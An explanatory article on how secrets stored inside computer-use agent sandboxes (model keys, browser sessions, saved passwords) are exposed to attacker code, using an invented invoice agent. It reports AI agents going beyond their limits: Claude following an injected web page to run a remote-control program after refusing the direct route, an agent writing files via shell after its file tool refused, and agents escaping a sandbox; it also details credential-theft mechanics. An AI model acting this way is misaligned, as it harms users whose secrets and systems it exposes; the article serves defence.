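# Secrets left inside computer-use agent sandboxes

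## What a sandbox protects and what it leaves exposed

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer roughly as a person would. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, and often with shell commands. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that such an agent can work with any application a human can operate, without a custom integration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such models.

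Developers commonly run the agent in a sandbox (a virtual machine or container) to protect the files and accounts on the host computer. But an agent that does useful work usually needs secrets, which are keys, passwords, tokens and session cookies that prove identity or permission to a service. These tend to be stored in the sandbox with the agent. Although the sandbox stops code from getting out, the usual designs do not stop code inside it from reading those secrets.

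Some products don't use a sandbox. When Claude, Anthropic's model, works on a customer's own desktop, there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. The customer relies instead on per-application permissions and scans for signs of attack. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 users of AI coding agents, which it treats as anecdotal, in which fewer than 40% ran the agent in a sandbox. The exposure described here therefore affects people who already take a precaution that many others skip.

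### The agent loop

The model controls the machine only through a program called the agent loop, which sends the model what the agent sees and carries out the actions the model returns. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes a cycle in which the developer's program sends the model the user's task and a set of 17 actions it may request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing. The model replies with one action or a short batch. The program performs them in order in the sandbox and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. Google describes the same cycle for its Gemini models, where a safety system may also block an action or hold it until the user confirms.

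Computer-use agents routinely run newly written code as well as clicking. Anthropic's example also gives Claude a command line and a text editor, which Claude typically uses alongside the screen. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write whole scripts, which the developer's program then runs in an isolated browser or desktop. An attacker who can influence which code the agent runs therefore does not have to break through any security controls to start it.

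Where the loop runs also matters, because the loop must send a model API key (the secret the provider uses to identify and bill a customer) with every call to the model. Anthropic's reference implementation runs the loop in the same container as the desktop. In a sample desktop from OpenAI, only the program on the host reads the key.

### Containers, virtual machines and microVMs

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs get access to files, memory and the network by making system calls to the kernel.

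A container is a group of ordinary programs that run on the host with their own file system, list of running programs and network, but share the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that untrusted code in a Linux container calls the host kernel directly. Whoever sets up the container can block some of these system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 of them to run properly, so a strict filter soon breaks software. A flaw in any call that is still allowed could let the code escape the container. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls itself before they reach the host kernel.

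A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code that takes full control of this guest kernel must still get through the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Monitors can be large. QEMU, a common one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code.

A microVM is a virtual machine with the monitor cut down to essentials. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built to run its customers' code, has about 50,000 lines of code, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per machine. According to lecture notes from MIT, code in a container can make all but 44 Linux system calls, while a Firecracker virtual machine needs 36 of the host's. According to the same notes, people find fewer than one flaw a year that lets code escape a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* cautions that virtual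 machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, since much depends on the monitor and the code that imitates devices.

Agents do escape sandboxes. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of their sandbox and the local network, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the argument about secrets holds even if no agent can escape.

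### Prompt injection and attacker code

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page, file or message and that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Computer-use agents are hard to protect from it. Seip and colleagues observe that a screenshot mixes an application's own controls with text written by strangers, without labeling which is which. A click is also ambiguous, because its effect depends on what is under the cursor. They write that training and classifiers make these attacks succeed less often but cannot guarantee that none will succeed.

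The planted text is rare on the open web. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl of 1.2 billion addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one in 78,000. That rarity does little to protect an agent that reads incoming mail, because an attacker can send the text straight to it.

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found in web pages or images. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the warning on launch day. A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested how far this could go and published the result as *ZombAIs* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

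Rehberger prepared a server for controlling other machines remotely and a program that connects a machine to it. Rehberger first tried to make Claude download the program through the command line, but Claude refused, objecting to the untrusted address. Rehberger then tried an approach closer to how a swindler would trick a person, using a web page with one plain sentence asking the visitor to download a program and run it. Claude clicked the link, searched for the file after not finding it where it first looked, made it executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, which let Rehberger open a command line on the machine Claude had been operating.

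Rehberger's program is an example of attacker code, meaning a program or command that an attacker chooses and the hijacked agent runs inside the sandbox. Once the code is running, the model's training no longer constrains it. The code also has the agent's permissions, so it can normally open any file the agent can. This is because an operating system grants permissions to user accounts. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks which account the program runs under, but it cannot check whether the account's owner wanted the program to run.

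The demonstration is thin evidence about present agents. Rehberger succeeded with one page against a beta product that is now two years old, and did not take a secret or get outside the machine. But the demonstration does show that an agent can go from reading a page to running a stranger's program, which is the step that matters here. Rehberger repeated that step in 2025 with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by adapting a trick that criminals use on people, and reported that nearly all the variations worked. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist injections and added classifiers that scan screenshots for them. It reports low but not zero success rates for attackers, and still advises developers to keep the older precautions.

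### Isolation and confidentiality

A "secure" sandbox can mean one that provides isolation, so that code inside it cannot reach the host, or confidentiality, so that code inside it cannot read the data stored there. In *AI ClickFix*, Embrace The Red's write-up of the 2025 demonstration, Rehberger remarks that people who deploy these systems often forget the difference, and that an isolated machine may still hold secrets, API keys or source code.

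Stronger isolation does not make the secrets inside a sandbox more confidential. If a developer moves an agent from a container to a Firecracker microVM, there are far fewer ways to reach the host, but a password file in the agent's home folder is just as readable as before. Stronger isolation can even make theft harder to notice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate monitoring software cannot see into the virtual machine of Cowork, the company's desktop product for office work. Such software would presumably also miss a program searching the files there.

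Prasakis draws a similar distinction based on direction. A "south boundary" protects the host from the sandbox, and a "north boundary" keeps data in the sandbox from leaving over the network and protects outsiders from the agent. The north boundary differs slightly from confidentiality, because code that has read a password may be able to use it through a connection the agent needs for its work, without sending the password out of the sandbox. The north boundary is also hard to enforce. Anthropic, comparing sandboxes for its coding agent, warns that any sandbox that permits outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read. In Cowork, a planted file led Claude to send a user's documents to an attacker through an approved destination, even though the sandbox "worked perfectly," according to the engineers.

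A sandbox protects secrets that stay on the host. Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel and file system and can access only the folders the product shares with it, while the user's credentials remain in the host's password store. The virtual machine enforces this separation, but the protection still depends on someone deciding what to put inside it.

Anthropic's guide for computer use has treated isolating the agent and protecting secrets as separate precautions from early on. It recommends running the agent in its own virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, to guard against accidents and direct attacks on the system, and keeping sensitive data such as login details away from the model, to guard against theft. It also recommends limiting the agent to a list of permitted internet domains and having a human confirm consequential decisions. *Computer use (beta)*, an older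 version from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists the virtual machine and the login information separately in almost the same words. The current guide's stated reason for the domain list is "to reduce exposure to malicious content", but the list also limits where a stolen secret can be sent, which is at least as important for protecting secrets.

Other guides also distinguish between isolating the agent and protecting sensitive data. OpenAI recommends using an isolated browser or virtual machine, and also keeping credentials out of page text and screenshots. Google recommends a sandbox to isolate the agent from the host, but advises against using the agent for tasks that involve sensitive data. For users of the agent program OpenClaw, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends keeping credentials and private files outside the sandbox so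 that a manipulated agent can't find anything worth stealing there.

The advice about login information has two problems. First, it covers what the *model* can access, but attacker code isn't limited to what the model sees. A password in the browser's store may never appear in a screenshot or a prompt, yet a program running under the agent's account may still be able to retrieve it. Second, much of the work people want done requires a login. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains how to pass the model a username and password when it has to log in, and warns that this raises the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI's sample desktop avoids the need for a login by giving the agent a fictional note to type in an editor, with no internet connection and no credentials, but few jobs are like that.

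### An invoice agent and five premises

An invented example will serve for the whole subject. A small wholesale firm has an agent that handles supplier invoices. The agent works in a virtual machine with its own kernel and no access to the host's files. Every morning it opens the firm's mailbox, reads the new invoices, enters them in an online accounting service, copies the documents to the firm's archive server and puts a backup in cloud storage. For this the virtual machine holds five secrets:

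- a model API key, because the agent loop runs inside the machine;
- a logged-in session at the accounting service;
- the saved password for the mailbox;
- an SSH key, which is a file that lets its holder log in to the archive server;
- a cloud token for the backup storage.

Each has a plain reason to be there. Anyone in the world, meanwhile, can send the firm an invoice.

For such an attacker to do harm by way of a secret, five things must be true:

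1. Attacker code can run in the sandbox.
2. That code can read a secret there, or use it.
3. The attacker can get the secret out, or use it in place.
4. The service accepts the secret.
5. The secret opens something valuable.

The list doesn't include the host, so the argument holds even if the virtual machine is flawless. The list also includes somewhat more than an attacker needs, because a hijacked model could open the accounting service and make a payment without running any of the attacker's code. Such code is more dangerous, though, because it keeps running after the model has moved on and can search for secrets that never appeared on the model's screen.

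The premises do not hold equally for all five secrets. The API key is probably a bearer secret, which works for whoever presents it, from any machine, so a thief who copies it can run up charges. A thief may not need to copy the accounting session, because the browser in the virtual machine is already logged in and must be able to reach the accounting service. The archive server might accept the SSH key only from the firm's own network, which would stop an outsider with a copy but not code running in the virtual machine. If the cloud token only allows adding new files to one folder, an attacker gains little by stealing it.

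Every defence removes at least one condition that an attack depends on. Training, classifiers and human confirmation aim to keep attacker code from running. A credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to approved requests, keeps attacker code from reading the secret, although the code may still be able to send requests through the broker. Egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent about which network destinations the sandbox may reach, makes it harder to send secrets out. A bound secret works only with a key or device that the thief lacks, so the service rejects the thief's requests. Narrowing a secret's scope, the actions and data it gives access to, reduces what the thief gets.

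A defense can make a premise less likely or rule it out entirely. The chance of a loss is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises holding, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. Better training reduces the risk to all five secrets by making attacker code less likely to run, but it doesn't bring that chance to zero. Removing the SSH key from the virtual machine makes it impossible for attacker code to read the key there, however easily the model is tricked, but doesn't protect the other four secrets.

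## Model API keys passed as environment variables

Developers usually pass the model API key to the agent loop as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The invoice agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, so on an ordinary Linux system nearly everything the agent runs can read the key.

### How a variable spreads

Passing keys as environment variables is a convention older than AI agents. It keeps keys out of source code, which may end up in public repositories, and lets a developer run the same program with a different key on each machine. OpenAI's *Environment variables*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, recommends variables for "automation secrets". The company's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for the name of the variable that holds a model provider's key, and discourages users from writing the key itself into the settings file.

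When one program starts another, it passes on a copy of its own environment variables unless it supplies a different list. A key that the developer sets for the agent loop therefore reaches the command line that the loop opens, the scripts that run there and the programs those scripts call, even if none of them requests it. If the hijacked invoice agent runs a stranger's program, that program normally has the model key as soon as it starts.

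A program can also read a key that it did not inherit. Linux lets a program read the environment variables that any other program under the same user account started with. So even if the loop doesn't pass the key to the commands it runs, those commands can usually read it from the loop's own variables.

Storing an API key securely doesn't protect it once it's in an environment variable inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping long-lived credentials in a secrets manager, a service built to store them, but warns that putting a stored secret into the sandbox's environment still exposes it to code the agent writes.

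Environment variables can also leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked working passwords.

### The Ring-0 audit

*Ring-0 by Default*, an audit published by Li, Huang and colleagues in October 2026, compares coding agents with operating systems. Its main criticism is that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The title likens this to ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, which is normally reserved for the kernel. The researchers found no counterpart in agents for 65 of the 116 mechanisms that operating systems textbooks describe, and most of those 65 are protections.

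The tests covered 25 of the mechanisms on three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. A relay connected all three agents to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and kept the API key outside the container. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, to test whether the software would block an action regardless of what the model decided. In others, the real model chose the actions, usually in five runs per test.

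Li and colleagues tested whether the agents protect environment variables by putting a secret among those of another program running under the same account. The scripted runs read the secret under all three agents. When asked to read it, the real model printed the value in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, it masked the value before printing it every time. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's behavior, since none of the three agents blocked the read. Masking therefore offers no protection against attacker code, which can read the value directly.

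The audit's broader conclusion is that these agents do not isolate credentials. According to the audit, the agent's tool programs, sub-agents (agents that the first one starts) and connected tool servers all inherit credentials stored in variables and configuration files, and any program run by the same user can read them. The experiment supports the claim about programs run by the same user. The claim about inheritance is a general description of how the agents work, and it needs qualifying because Codex can remove some variables before it runs a command.

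The audit also found that the agents enforce many restrictions in individual tools, so a command can do what a tool refuses. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but the model wrote the file from the command line in all five real-model runs, in four of them after a refusal. That test covered writing, but a rule that only stops the file tool from reading a configuration file with keys in it would presumably fail in the same way.

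The audit did not cover computer-use agents, but its result on variables should still apply to them, because Linux, not the agent, controls whether one program can read another's variables. The nine disclosures in 15 runs are much weaker evidence about other cases. The researchers tested only one model and asked it directly for the secret, without injected text, and five runs per agent are too few for a reliable rate.

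### Administrator rights and separate accounts

The kernel decides whether one program may inspect another mainly by comparing their user accounts, and the administrator account passes nearly all of these checks. If the agent can act as administrator, attacker code can too. It can then read the variables, memory and files of every program in the sandbox, and switch off protections that run there, such as a local firewall. Developers have a good reason to grant administrator rights, since they let the agent install software and the virtual machine protects the host from mistakes, but these rights also remove any barrier between accounts inside the machine.

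A developer can protect the key by running the agent loop under one account and the agent's commands under another that has no administrator rights. The kernel then blocks attacker code running under the second account from reading the loop's environment variables or private files. This arrangement has two gaps. The loop may still pass the key to a command it starts, because the command can inherit the loop's environment variables even when it runs under a different account. And on a typical Linux system, every account can see the full command that started each running program, including any key typed into it.

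In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of written rules restrains coding agents. The experiment also showed that a restricted account can protect files while leaving API keys exposed. Each agent ran in a container under an account with few rights, which could not read the hidden tests used for scoring. Dhuri searched 807 records of the agents' steps and found that no agent had read those files. But the test software had left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in every agent's environment variables. In one run, the agent program OpenCode, working with a DeepSeek model, listed its variables and printed all four keys. In three runs, OpenCode listed the programs running in the container, which revealed details of the test set-up.

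No agent used another company's key, and the network rules allowed connections only to the model provider and a local test service. Nobody was attacking the agents, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often keys leak under attack. It does show that a container can leak all its keys even when its file restriction works.

In Dhuri's experiment, the agent loop and the commands it issued ran under the same user account, which separated them from the experimenter's files but not from each other. Deleting all four exposed keys would have stopped three of the four agents from working, because each of the three needed one of those keys to call its own model. Protecting such a key requires a boundary between the loop and the commands. That boundary would not protect the accounting session in the invoice agent's browser, because the browser has to run on the same side as the commands.

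### Running the loop inside or outside the sandbox

A developer can avoid the problem by running the agent loop outside the sandbox and sending only the actions into it. The loop then calls the model from the host or a server, so the sandbox needs no model key. Even attacker code with administrator rights in the sandbox would find no model key in any file or program's memory there.

OpenAI's sample desktop keeps the agent loop outside the sandbox, while Anthropic's reference implementation runs it inside the container, which must then hold the API key or have some other way to use it. OpenAI also publishes an example container for Codex with the loop inside. That container limits outgoing connections to a list of permitted destinations and keeps Codex's configuration between sessions.

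OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if the user in that example gives Codex full access inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, "including Codex credentials". OpenAI therefore advises using that set-up only with trusted code. Codex normally runs commands in its own sandbox, which by default blocks network access and restricts where they can write. That sandbox may not work inside a container, in which case OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and giving Codex full access. This is a sensible way to protect the host, but it removes that sandbox's block on network access, which made a stolen key harder to send out.

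Agenta, whose platform runs agents in cloud sandboxes, describes a similar weakness in its own product. According to its *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes*, the model key used to be an ordinary environment variable in the agent's sandbox, so a prompt injection that persuaded the agent to print its variables also printed the customer's key. Agenta now replaces most keys in the sandbox with placeholders.

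Putting everything in one container is probably popular because it is easy to distribute and start. Running the loop outside takes more work, and it protects the key only if the agent's actions take place in the sandbox. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalog of design decisions for the software around a model, describes the common mistake of sandboxing only an agent's commands when its tools for reading, searching or uploading files run in the loop itself, where the sandbox does not restrict them. If such a loop runs on the host, a hijacked model could use those tools to read the host's files, which may be worse than losing a model key.

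The agent loop can also run inside the sandbox while the key stays outside. In Li and colleagues' audit, a relay held the key and all three agents sent their requests through it. Attacker code in such a container could not read the key, but it might still send its own requests through the relay.

Moving the loop to the host would remove one of the wholesale firm's five secrets from the virtual machine without changing what the agent can do. The other four would stay because the programs that use them run there.

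### Removing variables by name

If the agent loop has to run inside the sandbox, it can at least remove secrets from the environment variables it passes to commands. In Codex, the user first chooses whether commands inherit all variables, a small core set or none. As OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains, an automatic filter can then drop any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and the user can exclude further patterns or list the only names to keep.

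It isn't clear whether this filter is on by default. Vaughan (2026), in a personal blog post titled *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, says that by default Codex passes on all variables except those the name filter removes. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the filter's setting without a default value, so a cautious user should set it explicitly.

Joshi proposes a slightly stronger rule. The loop removes variables with secret-sounding names from every command's environment, and always removes the one that holds the agent's own credential, whatever its name. A tool that needs a token gets it only with explicit approval.

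Filters of this kind catch most model keys, whose variables tend to have names like OPENAI_API_KEY, but miss secrets with less obvious names. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, recommends adding patterns for several that Codex's automatic filter would let through, including PGPASSWORD, which holds a database password, and DATABASE_URL, an address that often contains a password. A filter also can't remove copies that already exist elsewhere. Codex saves the state of the command line to speed up repeated commands, and Vaughan reports that this feature stores API keys in plain text.

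The filter also removes secrets that commands need. Vaughan describes tools that fail because the filter has removed GITHUB_TOKEN or SENTRY_API_TOKEN. The user sees an authentication error with no hint that Codex caused it, and after hours of debugging may well turn off the whole filter.

Joshi had a similar problem with Crewroom, Joshi's own agent program. A change that hid credential files by both location and name passed a security review, but the review covered only what the change blocked. A later check of ordinary work found that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the project's environment variable file, and that agents could not read this file at all for projects in certain folders. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of everyday tasks after every security change.

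Starting with no environment variables and adding only those a command needs avoids having to guess from their names which ones are secret. If the user forgets a variable, a tool fails, whereas a gap in a name filter exposes a secret. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available to setup scripts, then deletes them before the agent starts work. This suits a password for downloading software, but not a credential that the agent needs throughout its task.

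These methods all change the variables that a command receives, but not the loop's own. If the loop and the commands share an account, attacker code can still read the key from the loop's variables, as the scripted runs in the Ring-0 audit did with another program's secret. A filter alone therefore mostly prevents accidents, such as a model printing all its variables while looking for a setting. It protects against much more when the commands run under a separate account, which stops them from reading the loop's variables while the filter stops them from inheriting the key.

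A loop can also start without the key in its environment variables. Joshi recommends passing the key through a pipe, a direct channel between two programs, or keeping it only in memory. Li and colleagues note that Linux shows other programs only the variables a program had when it started, so a value it sets later never appears. But they also note that programs under the same account can access one another through debugging functions, so the key may still be readable in the loop's memory.

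### What a stolen model key opens

An attacker who controls the agent but doesn't have the key can still waste the customer's money by keeping the agent busy, since providers bill by the token (a small unit of text). Li and colleagues found no token budget in the agents they studied. That waste ends when someone stops the agent, but a thief who has copied the key can keep spending until the customer revokes it. A spending limit on the account would cap the bill, but a thief who reached the limit could leave the firm's agent unable to process invoices.

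Whether the thief gets more than free computing depends on the key's permissions. OpenAI tells developers who run agents through its service to give their application's key permission to call the model and to read and change agent sessions. An application that manages vaults, which presumably hold credentials, also needs permission to read and change the vaults. For the wholesale firm, the sessions a thief could read might include the text of every invoice the agent had read. With other providers, a key might also give access to files the customer had uploaded. OpenAI recommends creating a separate project for each application or workload, which should keep one stolen key from exposing the data of all the others.

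OpenAI has also designed a key on the assumption that attacker code will read it. In its agent service, a program called the executor runs in the developer's sandbox and connects the sandbox to OpenAI. The executor needs a key, which OpenAI says code written by the agent can read. This key can only connect environments, so it can't be used to call a model or open a session. The application's more powerful key stays outside the sandbox.

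A thief could presumably still use an executor key to connect their own machine, which might cause trouble if the service then sent that machine work meant for the real sandbox. But an executor key is much less valuable to a thief than the application key. The executor key is passed in a variable called CODEX_API_KEY, so a filter that checks only variable names would treat it like a key that can be used to spend the customer's money.

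## Logged-in browser sessions and saved passwords

The browser in the invoice agent's virtual machine stores two of the machine's secrets: the logged-in session at the accounting service and the saved password for the mailbox.

### How a cookie stands in for a login

When a person logs in to a website, the site checks the password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone. According to MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, the server then usually generates a session ID, records which user it belongs to and sends it to the browser. The browser usually stores the ID in a session cookie, a short piece of text that it automatically sends back to the site with each later request. The server looks up the ID to decide what each request may do.

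NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US government's guidelines on digital identity, prefers sessions to asking for the password on every page, because people who must log in constantly find workarounds that defeat the purpose of logging in. Under these guidelines, a session should inherit the level of assurance of the login that started it. A session that began with a password and a phone code therefore counts as a two-factor session until it ends, even though the server checked the phone only once.

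A copied cookie can bypass the second factor because a thief who puts it in another browser never reaches the login page, where the site would ask for the code. In the simplest design, the server checks only that the session ID is valid, which makes the cookie a bearer secret that works for anyone who has it. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, from an older edition of the guidelines, rates session hijacking as damaging as a failure of the login itself.

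According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, Claude's desktop app has its own browser, which can import cookies from the user's existing browser so that the user stays signed in. This legitimate feature also works only because many sites accept a session cookie from any browser that sends it.

A stolen cookie eventually stops working. NIST calls for one time limit on the whole session and another on inactivity. Activity resets the inactivity limit, so an agent that often visits the accounting service, or a thief, could keep the session open until it reaches the overall limit. Commercial sites set their own limits, which are often long. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that many cookies last long enough for attackers to enter accounts without the password, and that criminals trade and sell this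 access.

A site can also look for signs of theft and ask a suspicious visitor to log in again, but Ackerman and colleagues report that persistent attackers could often get around such checks. The researchers' remedy is a device-bound session, in which the browser must keep proving that it holds a key the thief cannot copy. Attacker code might still act through the logged-in browser, however.

Some cookies give access to more than one site. Many sites let people sign in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft. NIST points out that the provider and the site manage their sessions separately. When the site's session expires, the provider's session may still be active, in which case the user can sign back in to the site without entering a password. A thief with the provider's cookie could therefore get into services that the agent has never opened.

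### What collects in a browser profile

A browser keeps its cookies, history, saved passwords and settings in a folder called a profile. If the agent uses the same profile for every task, each login adds a cookie that stays until it expires or someone deletes it. Suppose the wholesale firm's agent logs in to the accounting service, then later logs in to other sites to look up a delivery, renew a software subscription and download a bank statement. On most mornings the agent needs only the accounting session, but a malicious invoice could expose all four sessions.

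NIST advises that session secrets used as bearer secrets should not survive a browser restart. Agent products tend to keep logins for longer, because users dislike signing in again for every task. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that stays logged in for later tasks until the login expires. Anthropic's built-in browser also remembers logins, and Anthropic warns that Claude can use them in every later session on that computer.

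Importing cookies adds logged-in sessions to a profile even faster. Anthropic's import screen selects every site by default. It labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first, which helps a careful user exclude them, but a user who clicks straight through copies the cookies for every site.

The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, explains that signing out of Chrome leaves previously synchronized passwords on the device unless the user chooses to delete them. A developer who signs in to a personal Chrome account while setting up a sandbox could unknowingly leave years of passwords there, even after signing out. If that sandbox becomes the template for others, every copy may include those passwords.

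Deleting a cookie is also less thorough than logging out. OpenAI tells users that clearing a site's data signs the cloud browser out of that site, but this removes only the browser's copy of the cookie. The server may still accept a copy stolen earlier. A user who suspects theft should end the session on the website itself, preferably with an option that ends every session on the account.

### Encryption on disk

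Browsers usually encrypt cookies and passwords before writing them to disk. But a browser has to reopen logged-in sites without asking the user for a key, so the key must be available whenever the user is logged in to the computer. Someone who steals a switched-off laptop gets the encrypted files without a usable key, but an attacker's code runs while the user is logged in and the key is available.

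On Windows, Chrome used to rely on a system service that protected its data from other users of the computer but not from programs running as the logged-in user, which is how most credential-stealing malware runs. Google (2024) added App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127. With this feature, a service with system privileges records Chrome's identity in the encrypted data and decrypts it only for Chrome. Google started with cookies, and Chrome now protects saved passwords the same way.

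Google says this makes theft harder and easier to notice, but does not claim to prevent it entirely. Malware that has administrator rights or injects its own code into Chrome can still get the data. SpyCloud's *Infostealers bypass new Chrome security feature* reports that the security company's analysts took apart one credential-stealing program and confirmed that it got around the new encryption.

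App-Bound Encryption probably gives less protection in an agent's Windows sandbox than on an office computer, because the agent may have administrator rights and there may be no antivirus program to detect theft. It also doesn't work properly when a browser profile moves between machines, so a company that loads a stored profile on a new virtual machine for each task might have to turn the encryption off.

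On macOS, Chrome encrypts saved passwords with a key stored in the Keychain, the system's password store. According to Google, the Keychain also ties access to the identity of the requesting program, which makes the key harder for other programs under the same account to get than it was under the older Windows scheme. Anthropic's cookie import works with Chrome and several related browsers on macOS and Linux, but only with Firefox on Windows. A likely reason is App-Bound Encryption, the newer Windows scheme, which would block Claude's app just as it blocks malware.

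A full Linux desktop has a similar store, called a keyring, for the browser's key. Small containers often lack one, because keyrings usually come with a complete desktop environment. Chromium's *Linux Password Storage* explains that the browser stores passwords in plain text if it finds no keyring, so any program that can open the profile can read them. Adding a keyring protects the passwords less if the sandbox has to unlock it after a restart with nobody present, because whatever unlocks it must also be available there.

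Anthropic's reference container runs Linux with Firefox, which protects less by default. Firefox stores cookies and other profile data on disk without encryption, according to nwipper, in *[meta] Encrypt sensitive storage*, a Mozilla bug tracker entry that was still open in June 2026. Firefox does encrypt saved passwords, but it keeps the key in the same profile. Mozilla's *Use a Primary Password to protect stored logins and passwords* warns that anyone who copies both files can read the passwords unless the user has set a Primary Password, which encrypts the key. A person has to type that password, so it doesn't work well for an unattended agent.

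Encrypting a browser profile on disk still protects it if a sandbox's disk image or backup leaks, as it would if a laptop were stolen, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Firefox without a Primary Password lacks this protection, as does a Chromium browser that has fallen back to plain text.

None of these systems reliably stops attacker code. Chromium's developers say that no application can defend itself against software running with the user's privileges, because such software can read the user's data and alter the programs the user runs. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. These admissions carry some weight because browser makers have good reason to present their protections favorably. A thief still has to do more work on some systems than on others, and the least in a minimal Linux container, which is a common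 choice for agents.

NIST recommends that websites use a setting that hides session cookies from scripts in web pages. The browser enforces this setting, so it helps against a malicious script on the accounting site, but it doesn't restrict a program that reads the browser's files or memory.

### How saved passwords differ from sessions

A saved password usually lasts longer than a session. It works until someone changes it, even if the firm has deleted the virtual machine, and a thief can use it to start new sessions. It may also work on other sites, for example if an employee reused the mailbox password for the firm's web shop. A session cookie is useful only at the site that issued it or at sites that trust that site's logins.

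A password may also allow changes that a session doesn't. *Broken Authentication and Session Management*, an archived page from the web security nonprofit OWASP, recommends that sites ask users to log in again before changing any account settings. On a site that does this, a thief with only the cookie could read the firm's invoices but not change its password. With the password, the thief might pass the extra check, change the password and lock the firm out.

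If a site requires a second factor, a thief with a stolen password still needs the code, whereas a stolen cookie comes from a login that has already passed that check. A cookie stolen from the invoice agent may therefore be more immediately useful than a password at an accounting service with two-factor login. At a mailbox without two-factor login, a stolen password would do more lasting damage than a cookie. The second factor no longer protects against a stolen password if the sandbox also stores the secret that generates the codes.

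Mailboxes need particular care because other services send password-reset links to them. A thief with the mailbox password, or just a mailbox session that is still active, could request a reset at the accounting service and read the link.

Chrome's password manager does not save the password of the Google account it uses for synchronization. Chromium's developers compare saving it to leaving the combination to a safe inside the safe, because a thief who got into the manager once would then have continuing access to every password, including those the user saved later.

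### Hidden from the model or hidden from the machine

A secret is hidden from the model if its value never appears in the text or images the model receives, and hidden from the machine if its value never enters the sandbox's files or memory. Hiding a password from the model keeps it out of screenshots, model output and conversation logs, and prevents an injected instruction from making the model repeat it. Protecting the password from attacker code requires hiding it from the machine.

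Putting the username and password in the prompt, the method in Anthropic's guide for developers, leaves the password in the conversation as well as in the browser.

The dots in a password field hide the password from anyone looking at the screen, including a model that works from screenshots. Chromium's developers stress that this is their only purpose, and that the browser "knows the password at many layers", including the page's JavaScript, the developer tools and the browser's memory. But passwords can also be exposed on the screen itself. Anthropic warns that Claude can see whatever is visible in the applications it has permission to use, so a password in an open note would be visible to the model.

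1Password for Claude, which connects the password manager 1Password to Anthropic's desktop app, shows how much a careful design can hide. It runs on the user's Mac, not in a sandbox, but 1Password documents it in unusual detail. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for a login. The user sees which login Claude requested and can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.

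After approval, the 1Password app sends the login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. According to 1Password, the extension keeps the login encrypted in memory, never writes it to disk and discards it within nine hours. Claude then stops reading the page while the extension checks that the page's address matches the one saved with the login, fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude reads the page again. Claude receives the login's title, username and saved web addresses, but never the password or the one-time code.

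1Password markets this as a "zero-exposure architecture", which is fair in that the model doesn't receive the password. But the company's security documentation lists two accepted risks. One is an attacker who has administrator rights or can run code under the user's account. The other is that scripts on the destination page can read what the extension enters. The second risk is hard to avoid with passwords, because the browser has to send the password to the site. The password is briefly in the page, where attacker code that controls the browser could copy it.

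Filling in a password only at sign-in exposes it briefly, which is safer than saving it on disk, where attacker code could find it at any time. To steal the password during the fill, the code must already be in place and interfere with the browser or the extension. But a successful sign-in also creates a session cookie, which remains after the password has left the page. 1Password says its guarantees do not cover what the agent does after signing in.

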